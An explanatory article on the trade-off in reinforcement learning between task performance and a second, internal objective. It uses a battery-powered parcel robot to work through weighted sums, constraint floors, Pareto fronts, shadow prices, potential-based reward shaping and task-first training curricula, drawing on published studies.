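# The trade-off between task performance and an internal objective in reinforcement learning, and when restructuring can remove it

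## What are task performance and an internal objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Researchers have used it to teach robots to walk and programs to play backgammon and Go. Most of the theory concerns a single objective, success at a task, but designers often have a second one. For example, they may also want a robot to explore its surroundings, save battery power or avoid people. A few researchers also ask whether a learning program might have experiences whose quality should count too.

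Pursuing an internal objective may reduce an agent's task performance. In some cases, no behavior could avoid this loss. In others, a better-trained agent would have avoided it, or the loss disappears only because someone has described the same system differently. Distinguishing these cases requires exact definitions of both objectives and of the system they apply to.

### The elements of reinforcement learning

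A robot delivers parcels in an office building and runs on a rechargeable battery. It is similar to the can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a chapter of the field's standard textbook. The learner and decision-maker is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, which for now is only whether the battery is high or low. It then chooses an action, either to deliver or to recharge, and receives a new state and a reward from the environment. Each parcel delivered earns 1 and recharging earns 0. If the battery runs flat, the robot earns −3 and is stranded until somebody fetches it.

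A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Deliver when high, recharge when low" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every step. Policies differ in their return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 only the next reward matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the faster route is worth more. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite for a robot that never stops working.

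The choice of γ can change which policy is best. Suppose a delivery on a high battery always succeeds and leaves the battery low half the time. A delivery on a low battery succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the battery low. With probability 0.2 it strands the robot, which is rescued and returns with a high battery. Delivering on a low battery then earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average at the next step, and recharging earns nothing, so at γ = 0 the robot should deliver.

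At γ = 0.9 the answer flips. Write V(high) and V(low) for the expected return from each state under the policy that recharges when low. Then

V(low) = 0.9 × V(high)

V(high) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(high) + 0.5 × V(low))

and the solution is V(high) = 6.90 and V(low) = 6.21. The policy that always delivers has an expected return of only about 5.07 from a high battery.

An agent rarely knows the probabilities that went into this sum. It learns a value estimate instead, a prediction of the return from a given state onward, and corrects the prediction as rewards come in. The correction runs on the temporal-difference (TD) error:

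TD error = reward + γ × new estimate − old estimate

If the robot's estimates are correct and a delivery leaves the battery high, the TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 6.90 − 6.90 = 0.31, meaning the delivery went slightly better than predicted. If the same delivery drains the battery to low, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 6.21 − 6.90 = −0.31. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the errors average zero, as they must when the estimates are correct. Many algorithms also use the TD error to adjust the policy, making the action just taken more likely in similar situations if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative.

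Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and even the computation of its reward. The parcel robot's battery is therefore part of the environment, even though it is inside the robot's body. They add that the boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in different places for different purposes, and that a complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary.

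### Two scores for one system

In the example so far, the robot looks after its battery because a stranded robot delivers nothing. Battery care is a means to the task, so the designers need to track only the parcel reward. If they also want to delay buying a new battery, an expense the parcel reward leaves out, they need to track a second number.

Task performance, *p*, measures the system's outward behaviour on the task its designers care about. For the robot, it might be the number of parcels delivered per day. The internal objective, *q*, measures something other than success on the task, often a state or signal inside the agent. For the robot, it might be the share of time steps on which the charge reading is between 20 and 80 per cent, because batteries are thought to wear faster when very full or very empty.

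*q* could be defined in other ways for the same robot. It could depend on a bodily drive, which measures how far internal variables are from their preferred values. If the preferred charge is 60 per cent, a reading of 35 gives a drive of 25, and *q* rises as the drive falls. To discourage energy use, *q* could be minus the electricity the robot consumes. For a rule of conduct, such as slowing to walking pace near people, *q* could be minus the number of breaches. Sutton and Barto similarly propose negative rewards for a robot that bumps into things or gets yelled at.

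A curiosity bonus is an intrinsic reward for finding things out. The agent receives intrinsic reward for its own states or discoveries, not for success on the task. One common way to use it is in a weighted sum with the task reward, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Designers usually add the bonus because they hope exploration will eventually improve task performance, and they can reduce its weight during training. A bonus that persists may bias the trained policy away from the task's optimum, according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

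Curiosity also shows how poorly a formula for *q* can match the idea behind it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm may ring once, at a time the agent does not know in advance, or never. At startup the agent picks one of two permanent modes. In the first, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays dark. In the second, it isn't told, but the display keeps responding to its button presses with digits and random colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so watching it teaches nothing. Yet under a reward for surprising observations, every optimal policy chooses the display, for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent gets the highest possible *q* but gives up the chance to learn at startup whether the alarm will ring, which is the one fact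 worth knowing.

The fifth example is the quality of the agent's own experience, if it has any. In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) explores what would follow if AI agents had qualia (subjective experiences such as pain and pleasure) and somebody had reason to improve them, without claiming that this is true. To help specify *q*, Thomas also assumes that processes in an AI agent that work like those behind human experiences produce similar experiences. Thomas then tries the amount of reward and the size of the TD error as measures of how good an experience is, but in later slides on the same work reports finding no satisfying measure.

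The analysis is useful even to readers who find the premise far-fetched, because its algebra applies to any number computed from the same variables, such as a score for pleasure, surprise or charge readings.

### Base environment, interface and agent

Thomas divides the system into three parts. The base environment is the world in which the task takes place, here the building, the parcels, the wheels and the battery. The agent is the learning algorithm together with its memory, which holds the policy, the value estimates and whatever else it carries from one step to the next. Between them sits the agent-environment interface, a layer that can alter what the agent perceives, the rewards it receives and what its actions do. One time step runs as follows:

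1. The base environment moves to a new state, which depends on its previous state and on the last action that reached it.
2. The interface receives a perception of that state and updates its own memory, if it has one. It then passes a perception, altered or not, to the agent. The reward travels as part of this perception.
3. The agent updates its memory, which is where learning happens, and picks an action.
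4. The interface converts the agent's action into the action that reaches the base environment.

An interface that alters nothing is the identity interface, and with it the system reduces to the ordinary pair of agent and environment.

Thomas's motivating case is a rat in a two-compartment box that an experimenter wants to train to cross to the other side whenever a light comes on. One interface gives the rat electric shocks until it crosses, and another gives it food if it crosses quickly. In principle both can train the same behaviour, but the second gives the rat a better life if rats feel anything. Changing the interface in this case improves the rat's experience with little or no loss in task performance, which is the result we would like in general.

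To reason about such changes, Thomas restricts what each score may depend on. Task performance reads only what happens in the base environment: its states and the actions that reach it. The internal objective reads only the agent's perceptions, memory and actions. If two systems match in the first group of quantities, they have the same *p*, however differently their agents work inside. If they match in the second group, they have the same *q*. (In the slides, Thomas lets *p* read the interface's own perception as well. That perception is a function of the base state, so little changes.)

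Because *q* depends on the charge reading the agent receives, *q* can change even when the robot's behavior does not. Suppose the interface adds ten points to every reading and the agent subtracts them before making any decision. The robot drives the same routes and wears out its battery at the same rate, but *q* changes. A designer who cares about the battery itself has to make sure that the reading stays accurate. A rule of conduct has the same weakness, since the robot can lose points for bumping into somebody only if the bump shows up in its perceptions.

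Thomas's *p* is incomplete too, because it ignores how the system computes its actions. A robot whose processor uses twice as much electricity to make the same deliveries has the same *p*. Thomas concedes that this rules out some reasonable definitions of performance, and accepts it for simplicity.

Both scores, *p* and *q*, are for a learning algorithm and an interface in a fixed base environment, rather than for a single policy. The agent's policy changes as it learns, so its early mistakes can count towards both scores along with its later behaviour. This is realistic, but a low score may then reflect slow learning as much as a real conflict between the objectives.

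### Four ways to combine the scores

Two numbers do not rank policies until somebody decides how to weigh them. Thomas lists four ways:

- Maximise a weighted sum, λ*q* + (1 − λ)*p*, where the weight λ lies between 0 and 1.
- Maximise *p* among the options whose *q* reaches some floor.
- Maximise *q* among the options whose *p* reaches some floor.
- Maximise *p*, and use *q* only to break ties.

The parcel robot example shows that the choice matters. In this version, the robot has a finer gauge, from 0 to 100 per cent, and its designers can pick only from the five policies below. The numbers are invented.

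| Policy | Parcels per day (*p*) | Healthy readings, % of steps (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the battery down, charge to full every evening | 100 | 20 |
| Run the battery down, hold at 80% overnight, top up at dawn | 100 | 30 |
| Add a recharge at midday | 92 | 60 |
| Recharge whenever the reading falls to 30% | 75 | 75 |
| Work half days | 50 | 90 |

Each of the four rules selects a different policy for the same robot with the same two scores. With λ = 0.5, the weighted sums from top to bottom are 60, 65, 76, 75 and 70, so the midday recharge is chosen. A floor of 70 on *q* leaves only the last two policies, and recharging at 30 per cent delivers more parcels than working half days. A floor of 50 parcels excludes no policy, so half days are chosen for their higher *q*. The tie-breaker selects the dawn top-up, which delivers as many parcels as evening charging and scores higher on battery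 care.

Some of these answers would coincide under other settings. The weighted sum also picks the dawn top-up if λ is below about 0.21, and half days if λ is above 0.625. Its choice depends on the units too. If the designers record battery care as a fraction from 0 to 1 and keep λ at 0.5, the parcels outweigh battery care and the weighted sum picks the dawn top-up. With a floor, the choice stays the same after the change of units, provided that the designers convert the floor as well.

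The choice of formulation depends on the kind of *q*. A weighted sum seems natural for an energy cost, where parcels and electricity both have a price. It is also the easiest to build, because designers can combine both parts into a single reward. Sutton and Barto do this with a robot arm that gets a reward of 1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty for jerky movement. But they also warn against rewarding anything except the real goal, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even if it loses the game.

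A rule of conduct is better expressed as a floor on *q*, since most people do not want a robot to accept more collisions for any number of extra parcels. However, there may be no policy that meets the floor. For example, no policy in the table would meet a floor of 95. Using *q* only as a tie-breaker never reduces task performance, but it does almost nothing to protect the battery because exact ties are rare in practice. A sixth policy that delivered one more parcel a year would be chosen even if it ruined the battery.

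Thomas looks for changes that raise *q* with little or no loss of *p*, which would help under all four, and does not choose among them. After the dawn top-up, the table contains no more such changes. The achievable set is the set of score pairs that some policy can reach, and every further gain in battery care within it means fewer parcels delivered.

### What restructuring can change

In the table only the policy varies. The building, the battery, the gauge and the learner's place in the system stay as they are. Restructuring means changing one or more of the following, in the hope of reaching a better pair of scores:

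- The learning procedure. Longer training, or a curiosity weight that fades on a better schedule, may bring the robot closer to the best policy its system allows. It does not add to what the system allows.
- The division into modules. One learner could handle deliveries and another the battery, with some rule for deciding which of them controls the wheels.
- The environment. A charger on every floor would shorten the detours, so that the robot could recharge more often and lose fewer parcels.
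- The rewards. The designers could pay the agent for healthy charge readings, or raise every reward it receives by the same amount. The first gives it a reason to behave differently. Whether the second improves anything is much less clear.
- The interface. It could warn the agent earlier that the battery is running low, or block the actions that would drain it.
- The agent boundary, which is the decision about which parts of a physical system count as the agent.

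Researchers disagree about how much of this may be changed. In the slides, Thomas allows changes to the rewards and perceptions but not replacement of the whole environment, since the robot still has to deliver parcels in this building. Moving the agent boundary is the most troublesome change, because it can alter *q* without improving anything for the part that does the task. Thomas at first treats the interface as part of the environment but later questions that choice. The choice permits what Thomas calls the dual agent-environment strategy, in which one agent does the task and a second, the only one whose *q* counts, is placed in an environment built to satisfy it.

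## Does serving an internal objective always cost task performance?

Serving an internal objective does not always reduce task performance. Suppose that only the policy can change, as in the parcel robot's table, and that a perfect optimiser finds the best policy under whatever rule the designers choose. The designers can then require a minimum level of the internal objective without reducing task performance if at least one of the policies that are best at the task already reaches that level. If none does, the requirement reduces task performance by an amount that depends on which other policies the system can follow.

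A perfect optimiser has no learning phase to score, so *p* and *q* now describe a single policy. Both are expected values, averaged over chance events in the environment and any random choices the policy makes.

### Mixing policies at random

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on both objectives and higher on at least one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines the Pareto front as the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the parcel robot had only the five policies in its table, the front would contain all of them except evening charging, which the dawn top-up dominates.

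The table shows only part of the achievable set, because the robot can also choose between policies at random. Suppose that each morning it picks the midday recharge with probability 1/3 and recharging at 30 per cent with probability 2/3, and that one day's choice does not affect the next. Its expected scores are

*p* = 1/3 × 92 + 2/3 × 75 = 80.7

*q* = 1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 75 = 70

Using only one policy from the table, the robot could manage at most 75 parcels a day while keeping battery care at 70 or above. Mixing two policies meets the same floor and adds between five and six parcels a day.

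The same sum works for any two policies A and B. If the robot picks A with probability m, its scores are m times A's scores plus (1 − m) times B's. As m goes from 0 to 1, the pair of scores moves along the straight line from B to A. The achievable set therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, which makes it convex.

The robot can make its random choices step by step instead of choosing a policy for the whole day. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses a policy's occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of these shares, and the possible occupation measures form a convex set. So for any mixture of whole policies, there is an ordinary policy that randomizes at each step and has the same expected scores.

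*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the exact shape of the trade-off for systems with finitely many states and actions, when policies are scored by long-run averages. With two objectives, the achievable set is a polygon, and the front is a chain of straight edges along its boundary. Each corner of the front corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The policies at the two ends of an edge differ in a single state, so the robot needs to randomise only in that state to reach a point between them.

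The right probability depends on how often each policy visits the state in question. Suppose policy A visits it on 40 per cent of steps and policy B on 10 per cent, and the designers want scores halfway between the two. By Luo and Pappas's formula, the robot should take A's action with probability 0.8, rather than 0.5. It returns to the state in 2.5 steps on average after A's action and in 10 after B's, so it must take A's action four times as often as B's to spend equal time following each policy.

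Luo and Pappas apply this to a sensor with limited energy that must decide when to transmit its measurements to a distant receiver. Every corner of the front is a threshold policy, which switches from silence to transmission at a set level, and they can compute the whole front without solving a decision problem. Their proof assumes that the system settles into a single recurring group of states under any fixed policy, so it doesn't cover a machine that can lock itself permanently into one of two modes, like the one with the alarm. For that machine, a coin toss at startup would still produce every point between the two modes, so the set of expected scores is also convex.

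Convexity can fail if the designers forbid random choices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on the two objectives. If the agent must take the same action forever, all three choices are on the Pareto front. A fair coin toss between the first two earns (1.5, 1.5) per step on average and dominates the third. Strictly alternating between them also dominates it if the discount factor γ is above 0.5, so forbidding random choices may reduce rewards only slightly if the agent can alternate. There is sometimes a good reason to forbid them, as in the survey's example of medical treatment, where few people would want a patient's treatment to be chosen at random.

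Convexity can also fail if the scores are not averages. Suppose a policy scores a *q* of 0 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4. Its average *q* is 3.2, but its median is 0, the same as if it never scored 8. Rules of conduct can raise a similar problem. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between careful and reckless driving may satisfy a limit on average collisions but exceed that limit on half of all days. If the designers want the limit to hold every day, they can't use this mixture, and the rule may reduce task performance more than the straight lines suggest.

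### The price of a floor

P(c) is the highest *p* among the policies whose *q* is at least c. P(c) never rises as c rises, because raising c can only rule out policies.

The loss in task performance from the floor is the highest *p* with no floor, minus P(c). It is zero exactly when some task-optimal policy meets the floor. If such a policy exists, the optimiser can use it and lose nothing. Conversely, if the loss is zero, the policy that achieves P(c) is task-optimal, and it meets the floor by definition. For the parcel robot, the two task-optimal policies deliver 100 parcels, and the higher of their *q* values is 30, so a floor lowers task performance only if it is above 30.

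If two policies are equally good at the task but differ in *q*, a designer who finds only the one with the lower *q* may conclude that raising *q* would reduce task performance. Someone who had found only evening charging, with its *q* of 20, would have got that wrong impression.

The shadow price is the task performance lost for each extra unit of *q* that the designers require. With mixing allowed, the parcel robot's shadow price is zero up to a floor of 30, then 0.27 parcels per point up to 60, 1.13 up to 75 and 1.67 up to 90. No policy meets a floor above 90. For every convex achievable set, the shadow price never falls as the floor rises. Suppose a fair coin decides between the best policies at two floors. This mixture meets the floor halfway between them and its *p* is the average of the two, so P at the halfway floor is at least that high. If the shadow price fell as the floor rose,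 P would be below this average. Paternain and colleagues prove the same for any number of floors at once.

This is fairly helpful to a designer, because the first improvements in the internal objective reduce task performance the least. Once battery care can't improve further without reducing deliveries, the next 30 points mean 8 fewer parcels a day, and the 30 after that mean another 42 fewer.

Shadow prices also explain the thresholds for the weighted sum λ*q* + (1 − λ)*p*. With this sum, the designers accept a loss of up to λ/(1 − λ) parcels per point of battery care, so the optimiser moves along the front until the shadow price exceeds that rate. Shadow prices of 0.27 and 1.67 give the two thresholds found earlier, λ = 0.21 and λ = 0.625. Paternain and colleagues show that weights and floors trace the same Pareto front if the rewards are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds the floor.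 Under those conditions, switching methods changes only how the designers choose a point on the front.

This assumes that the optimiser can pick any policy, but a neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match the action probabilities of every policy to within ε, the error in its occupation measure is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1, so a small mismatch at each step can add up when γ is close to 1.

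### What new options can do

A smaller example shows what happens when the system gains a policy. Suppose it starts with two policies, which score (*p*, *q*) = (10, 0) and (2, 8), and the designers require *q* to be at least 4. Choosing between the policies by a fair coin toss gives an average of (6, 4), the highest *p* of any mixture that meets this floor. The floor therefore lowers task performance by 4 units. Each required unit of *q* lowers *p* by one unit, so the shadow price is 1.

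The table shows how these numbers change when the designers add one more policy to the original two.

| Added policy | Best *p*, no floor | Best *p* with *q* ≥ 4 | Cost of the floor | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| (5, 3) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| (9, 8) | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| (10, 8) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (12, 0) | 12 | 7 | 5 | 1.25 |

The policy at (5, 3) changes nothing, because a mixture of the original two already reaches (7, 3). The policy at (9, 8) nearly removes the trade-off. An even mixture of it and (10, 0) scores (9.5, 4), and the old policy at (2, 8) is no longer needed. Only the policy at (10, 8) removes the trade-off entirely for every floor up to 8. For a floor of 4, a policy at (10, 4) would have been enough.

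In the last row, adding a policy that scores 12 on the task and 0 on the internal objective raises the best result under the floor from 6 to 7, so the designers are better off. But the floor now lowers the best result by 5 instead of 4, because the best result without a floor has risen by more, from 10 to 12. A team that tracks only the gap between the best results with and without the floor would record this improvement as a setback.

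New options cannot hurt a perfect optimiser if the old policies remain available with their old scores, because it can ignore the new options. New chargers that narrow the corridors and slow every delivery break this condition. A learner that has to find a good policy by trial and error may also do worse when it has more options. New options remove the trade-off only if they make some policy both best at the task and good enough on the internal objective.

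The original pair also shows that the correct weight may not be enough to meet the floor. At a shadow price of 1, the matching reward is *p* + *q*, and both policies and every mixture of them score 10. An optimiser with this reward may settle on (10, 0), which is optimal for the reward but violates the floor. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that knowing the correct weight may not help to identify the correct policy. To get exactly *q* = 4, the designers have to impose the floor itself or specify the mixture.

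### How strong can a preference be?

Designers who add a preference to the reward, without a floor, need to know how heavily they can weight it before the agent's best policy changes. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) derive bounds on this weight in *IncentRL*. Their agent receives the task reward minus β times a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of outcomes associated with an action and the distribution the designer prefers. It is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. It becomes infinite if an action can produce an outcome to which the designer gives zero probability, so for their bounds they assume that the designer gives every outcome at least some small probability.

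Here *p* is the expected discounted task reward and *q* is minus the expected discounted divergence. Let A be a policy that is best for the task alone and B one that is best for the combined reward. Since B is best for the combined reward,

*p*(B) + β*q*(B) ≥ *p*(A) + β*q*(A)

and therefore

*p*(A) − *p*(B) ≤ β × (*q*(B) − *q*(A))

On average, the agent never gives up more than β units of task reward for each unit of the internal objective that it gains. If the penalty at each step is at most C, the two values of *q* differ by at most C/(1 − γ), and the total loss is at most βC/(1 − γ). The argument does not depend on the KL divergence, and Wu and colleagues describe their proofs as standard.

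The second bound can be very loose. If the designer prefers one outcome with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.001, C is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, the bound on the loss in task reward is also about 6.9. If a task gives a reward of 1 on completion and nothing before, the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound adds no information.

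Wu and colleagues also give a condition under which the best policy does not change. Suppose every state has a single best action, and let Δ be the smallest loss in return, across all states, from taking the second-best action once and then behaving optimally. If βC/(1 − γ) is less than Δ, the task-optimal policy is still optimal for the combined reward, because any advantage the preference gives to other actions is too small to make up for that loss.

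The two-state parcel robot shows how conservative this condition is. With γ = 0.9, recharging on a low battery is worth 6.21 and delivering once is worth 5.91, so Δ is about 0.30. Suppose the charging station blocks a corridor and the designers subtract β from the reward each time the robot uses it. Then C = 1, and the condition guarantees that the policy stays the same for any β below 0.03. In the exact solution, the robot keeps recharging until β reaches about 0.59, twenty times the guaranteed level. The gap is large because the condition has to hold for the worst penalty of that size, and this one is much milder.

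If several actions are tied for best, the guarantee does not apply, because any positive β can break the tie. In one of the paper's examples, two actions both earn a task reward of 1 but differ in how well they match the preference. For every positive β, the agent chooses the better match and loses no task reward. When β is very large, the agent keeps its preference penalty close to the lowest possible level and uses the task reward only to choose among the policies that do so.

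In an exact example with a single decision, the designer prefers two outcomes with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. One action produces exactly these outcomes and earns no task reward. The other earns a reward of 1 but always leads to the second outcome, so its divergence is log 4, or about 1.386. The combined reward is 0 for the first action and 1 − β log 4 for the second. The best action switches at

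β = 1/log 4 ≈ 0.721

At β = 0.5 the agent still receives the full task reward, and at β = 0.75 it receives none. The condition for an unchanged policy is exact here because Δ is 1 and C is log 4.

The achievable set is the line from (1, −1.386) to (0, 0), and moving along it gives up 1/1.386 = 0.721 units of task reward per unit of *q* gained. This shadow price is also the value of β at which the optimum switches from one endpoint to the other. A designer who raises β gradually will therefore see no effect until β passes 0.721, and then lose all the task reward. To get half the reward for half the divergence, the designer would need to set a minimum value for *q* and choose between the two endpoints with a coin toss.

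Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment in MiniGrid DoorKey-8x8, a small simulated world in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The preference was a hand-designed penalty that grows with the agent's distance from the goal. After two million training steps, agents with β = 0.01 succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 90.5 per cent for agents with no penalty.

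If the difference is real, the preference helped the agents to learn. It can't have improved the best available policy, because no policy earns more task reward than the task-optimal one. But the difference may be due to chance, since there were only three training runs per condition and no measure of uncertainty. There was also no comparison with a plain distance penalty. The agents incurred a penalty of at least 2.76β on every step, even at the goal, so they may have learned faster simply because delay was penalised. We can't use the theory to decide between these explanations, because it covers a fixed preference and exact optimisation and has no results on how fast a neural network learns.

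### Rewards that behaviour cannot affect

Wu and colleagues plan a follow-up with six reward schemes. One of them uses distance in a form that leaves the best policy alone however large its weight. The form is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to the next state s′ the term

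F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To find what this adds to the return, write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through, and discount each term in the usual way:

- Step 1 adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- Step 2 adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- Step 3 adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore receives the same extra return from a given starting state, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

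In the parcel robot example, let the potential be 10 on a high battery and 0 on a low one, with γ = 0.9. The added reward is then −10 for draining the battery, 9 for recharging it, and −1 for each step it stays high. The discounted totals don't favor keeping the battery charged, although the individual rewards seem to. Over two steps, a robot that drains its battery and then recharges it collects −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9, and one that stays high collects −1 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.9. If the robot runs forever, the total is −10 whether it keeps the battery high, drains it and leaves it low, or keeps draining and recharging it. Starting from a high battery, the value of recharging when low therefore falls from 6.90 to −3.10, and the value of always delivering falls from 5.07 to −4.93, so the difference between them is still 1.83.

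Suppose now that the internal objective *q* is the discounted sum of these shaping terms. Every policy that starts on a high battery has a *q* of exactly −10, so a floor of −10 or lower does not reduce task performance, and no policy can meet a higher one. The shadow price is zero wherever the floor can be met, but only because behaviour cannot affect *q*. A floor on *q* therefore gives designers no way to protect the battery.

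When a run can end, this argument holds only if the leftover term does not depend on the agent's actions, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Designers usually ensure this by giving every final state a potential of zero. Without that rule, a robot whose run ended after five steps would get 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9 more points with a high battery level than with a low one. It would then have a reason to finish with a high battery level, which could change the best policy.

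Even a badly wrong potential, such as a mistaken estimate of how close a state is to the goal, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, though it may slow learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let an AI model that interprets images help supply the potentials.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, among extra rewards that depend on the state, the action and the next state, only potential-based ones preserve the best policies in every possible environment, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the task reward. Any other internal reward will therefore change the best policy in some environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand. The charging penalty is not potential-based, but a small β leaves the parcel robot's best policy unchanged because the robot would lose a lot of task reward by not recharging.

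*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a way to convert curiosity bonuses into potential-based form, so that they guide the agent during training without changing which policy is optimal. This suits designers who want curiosity only as an aid to the task. If they value exploration for its own sake, the conversion removes the lasting incentive to explore that they wanted to keep. The conversion is also hard to get right, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one earlier conversion can change the optimal policy.

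The cancellation still works if the potential changes over time, as long as each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma warns that if the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose state includes the learner's internal state, and does not carry over to the original task.

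Shaping does change how the agent learns. For Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a value estimate for every action in every state, Bahrpeyma reports that a learner that receives the shaping reward and starts with all its estimates at zero behaves exactly like a learner without shaping whose estimates start at Φ. This holds for the common rule of taking the action with the highest estimate, with or without occasional random actions. The potential is in effect the learner's first guess at the values, and a bad guess takes time to correct.

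## How much of a measured cost comes from training rather than from the task?

A perfect optimiser always reaches the best scores its system allows, but real learners usually fall short, with or without an internal objective. The difference in scores between an agent trained with the objective and one trained without it therefore reflects both the performance lost to the objective and how far each agent fell short of its best possible scores.

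Suppose the parcel robot's designers train one robot for deliveries alone. It learns to deliver 96 parcels a day, four fewer than the best policy. They train a second robot with a bonus for healthy battery readings, and it delivers 80 parcels with a battery score of 60. The measured cost is 16 parcels. But the midday recharge has the same battery score and delivers 92, so only 8 of the 16 are unavoidable. The rest comes from training:

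measured cost = unavoidable cost + second learner's shortfall − first learner's shortfall

16 = 8 + 12 − 4

The measured cost can be negative if the second objective helps the agent learn, as the distance penalty may have done in the DoorKey experiment.

Nobody knows the best policy for most real systems, so designers can't calculate how much of a measured cost comes from training. If they find a training method that raises the same system's score on one objective without lowering the other, part of the cost is avoidable. If they find no such method, the cost may be unavoidable, or they may not have searched well enough.

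### Penalties that stop exploration

A learner has to try an action to learn its value, and a penalty on actions can stop it from trying. Suppose a robot arm earns 10 for picking up a cube and loses 0.5 in energy penalties on every attempt. A skilled arm earns 9.5 per attempt. An untrained arm moves almost at random, succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and averages −0.49. Standing still earns 0, so the untrained arm learns to stand still and no longer collects the experience that would correct the mistake.

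*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) avoids this by teaching the task first. The reward is a weighted sum, (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward, where the behaviour reward covers qualities such as smooth movement and low effort. The weight w stays at zero until the task reward stops improving, then rises to its target over 200,000 steps. The program stores the two rewards separately for every past step, so it can recompute the sum under the new weight and keep learning from those steps.

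Tests of this approach covered 17 simulated tasks. Twelve came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simple bodies walk, swim or spin objects, with an added penalty for large actions. Four came from ManiSkill3, where a robot arm handles objects, with penalties for jerk, effort and abrupt commands. In the last task, a mobile robot had to reach a goal past obstacles while moving smoothly, at a set speed and close to a planned path. The baselines were the standard algorithms SAC and TD3, trained on the full reward from the start. Each result averages three training runs per algorithm.

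| Tasks | Measure | Full reward from the start | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3, w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| ManiSkill3, w = 0.25 | Combined reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Mobile robot, three weights | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Control Suite, w = 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Control Suite, w = 0.5 | Combined reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |

The combined reward is better evidence than the success rates that the baselines' losses were avoidable, because the baselines were trying to maximise it and the agents that learned the task first got more of it. Success rates alone would not show this, since an arm that moves more also incurs more penalties. In ManiSkill3, success can't exceed 100 per cent, so the unavoidable loss in success at the level of smoothness these agents reached is at most 2.4 percentage points. In the Control Suite, they gave up some smoothness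 for the extra task reward. With equal weights, the averages imply that the behaviour score fell from about 0.86 to 0.79.

The largest gains came where the baseline had not learned the task. In one Control Suite task, a finger has to spin an object. SAC trained with the full reward never learned to spin it and got a combined reward of 0.44, mostly for keeping still. When SAC was trained on the task first, its combined reward reached 0.83.

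The curriculum also failed on some tasks. On an easy finger-turning task, it lowered the combined reward from 0.71 to 0.65 with SAC and from 0.56 to 0.49 with TD3. It also did worse on a swimming task with TD3, though those runs varied widely. Freitag and colleagues mention an earlier three-stage curriculum for autonomous trucks that brought little benefit.

In ManiSkill3, both methods had success rates near zero when w was 0.75. This could be another exploration failure, or the reward could be badly chosen. Behaviour has three times the weight of the task at that setting, so standing still may be the best policy, in which case no better training method would raise the success rate. Something similar happened with the mobile robot. When w also scaled down the reward for reaching the goal, ignoring the goal earned more reward than reaching it, so the researchers moved the goal reward outside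 the weighted sum.

### What the alignment tax measures

Language model developers face the same problem when they train a capable model to behave well, for example to refuse to help with crimes. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the alignment tax, or the safety tax when the training is for safety.

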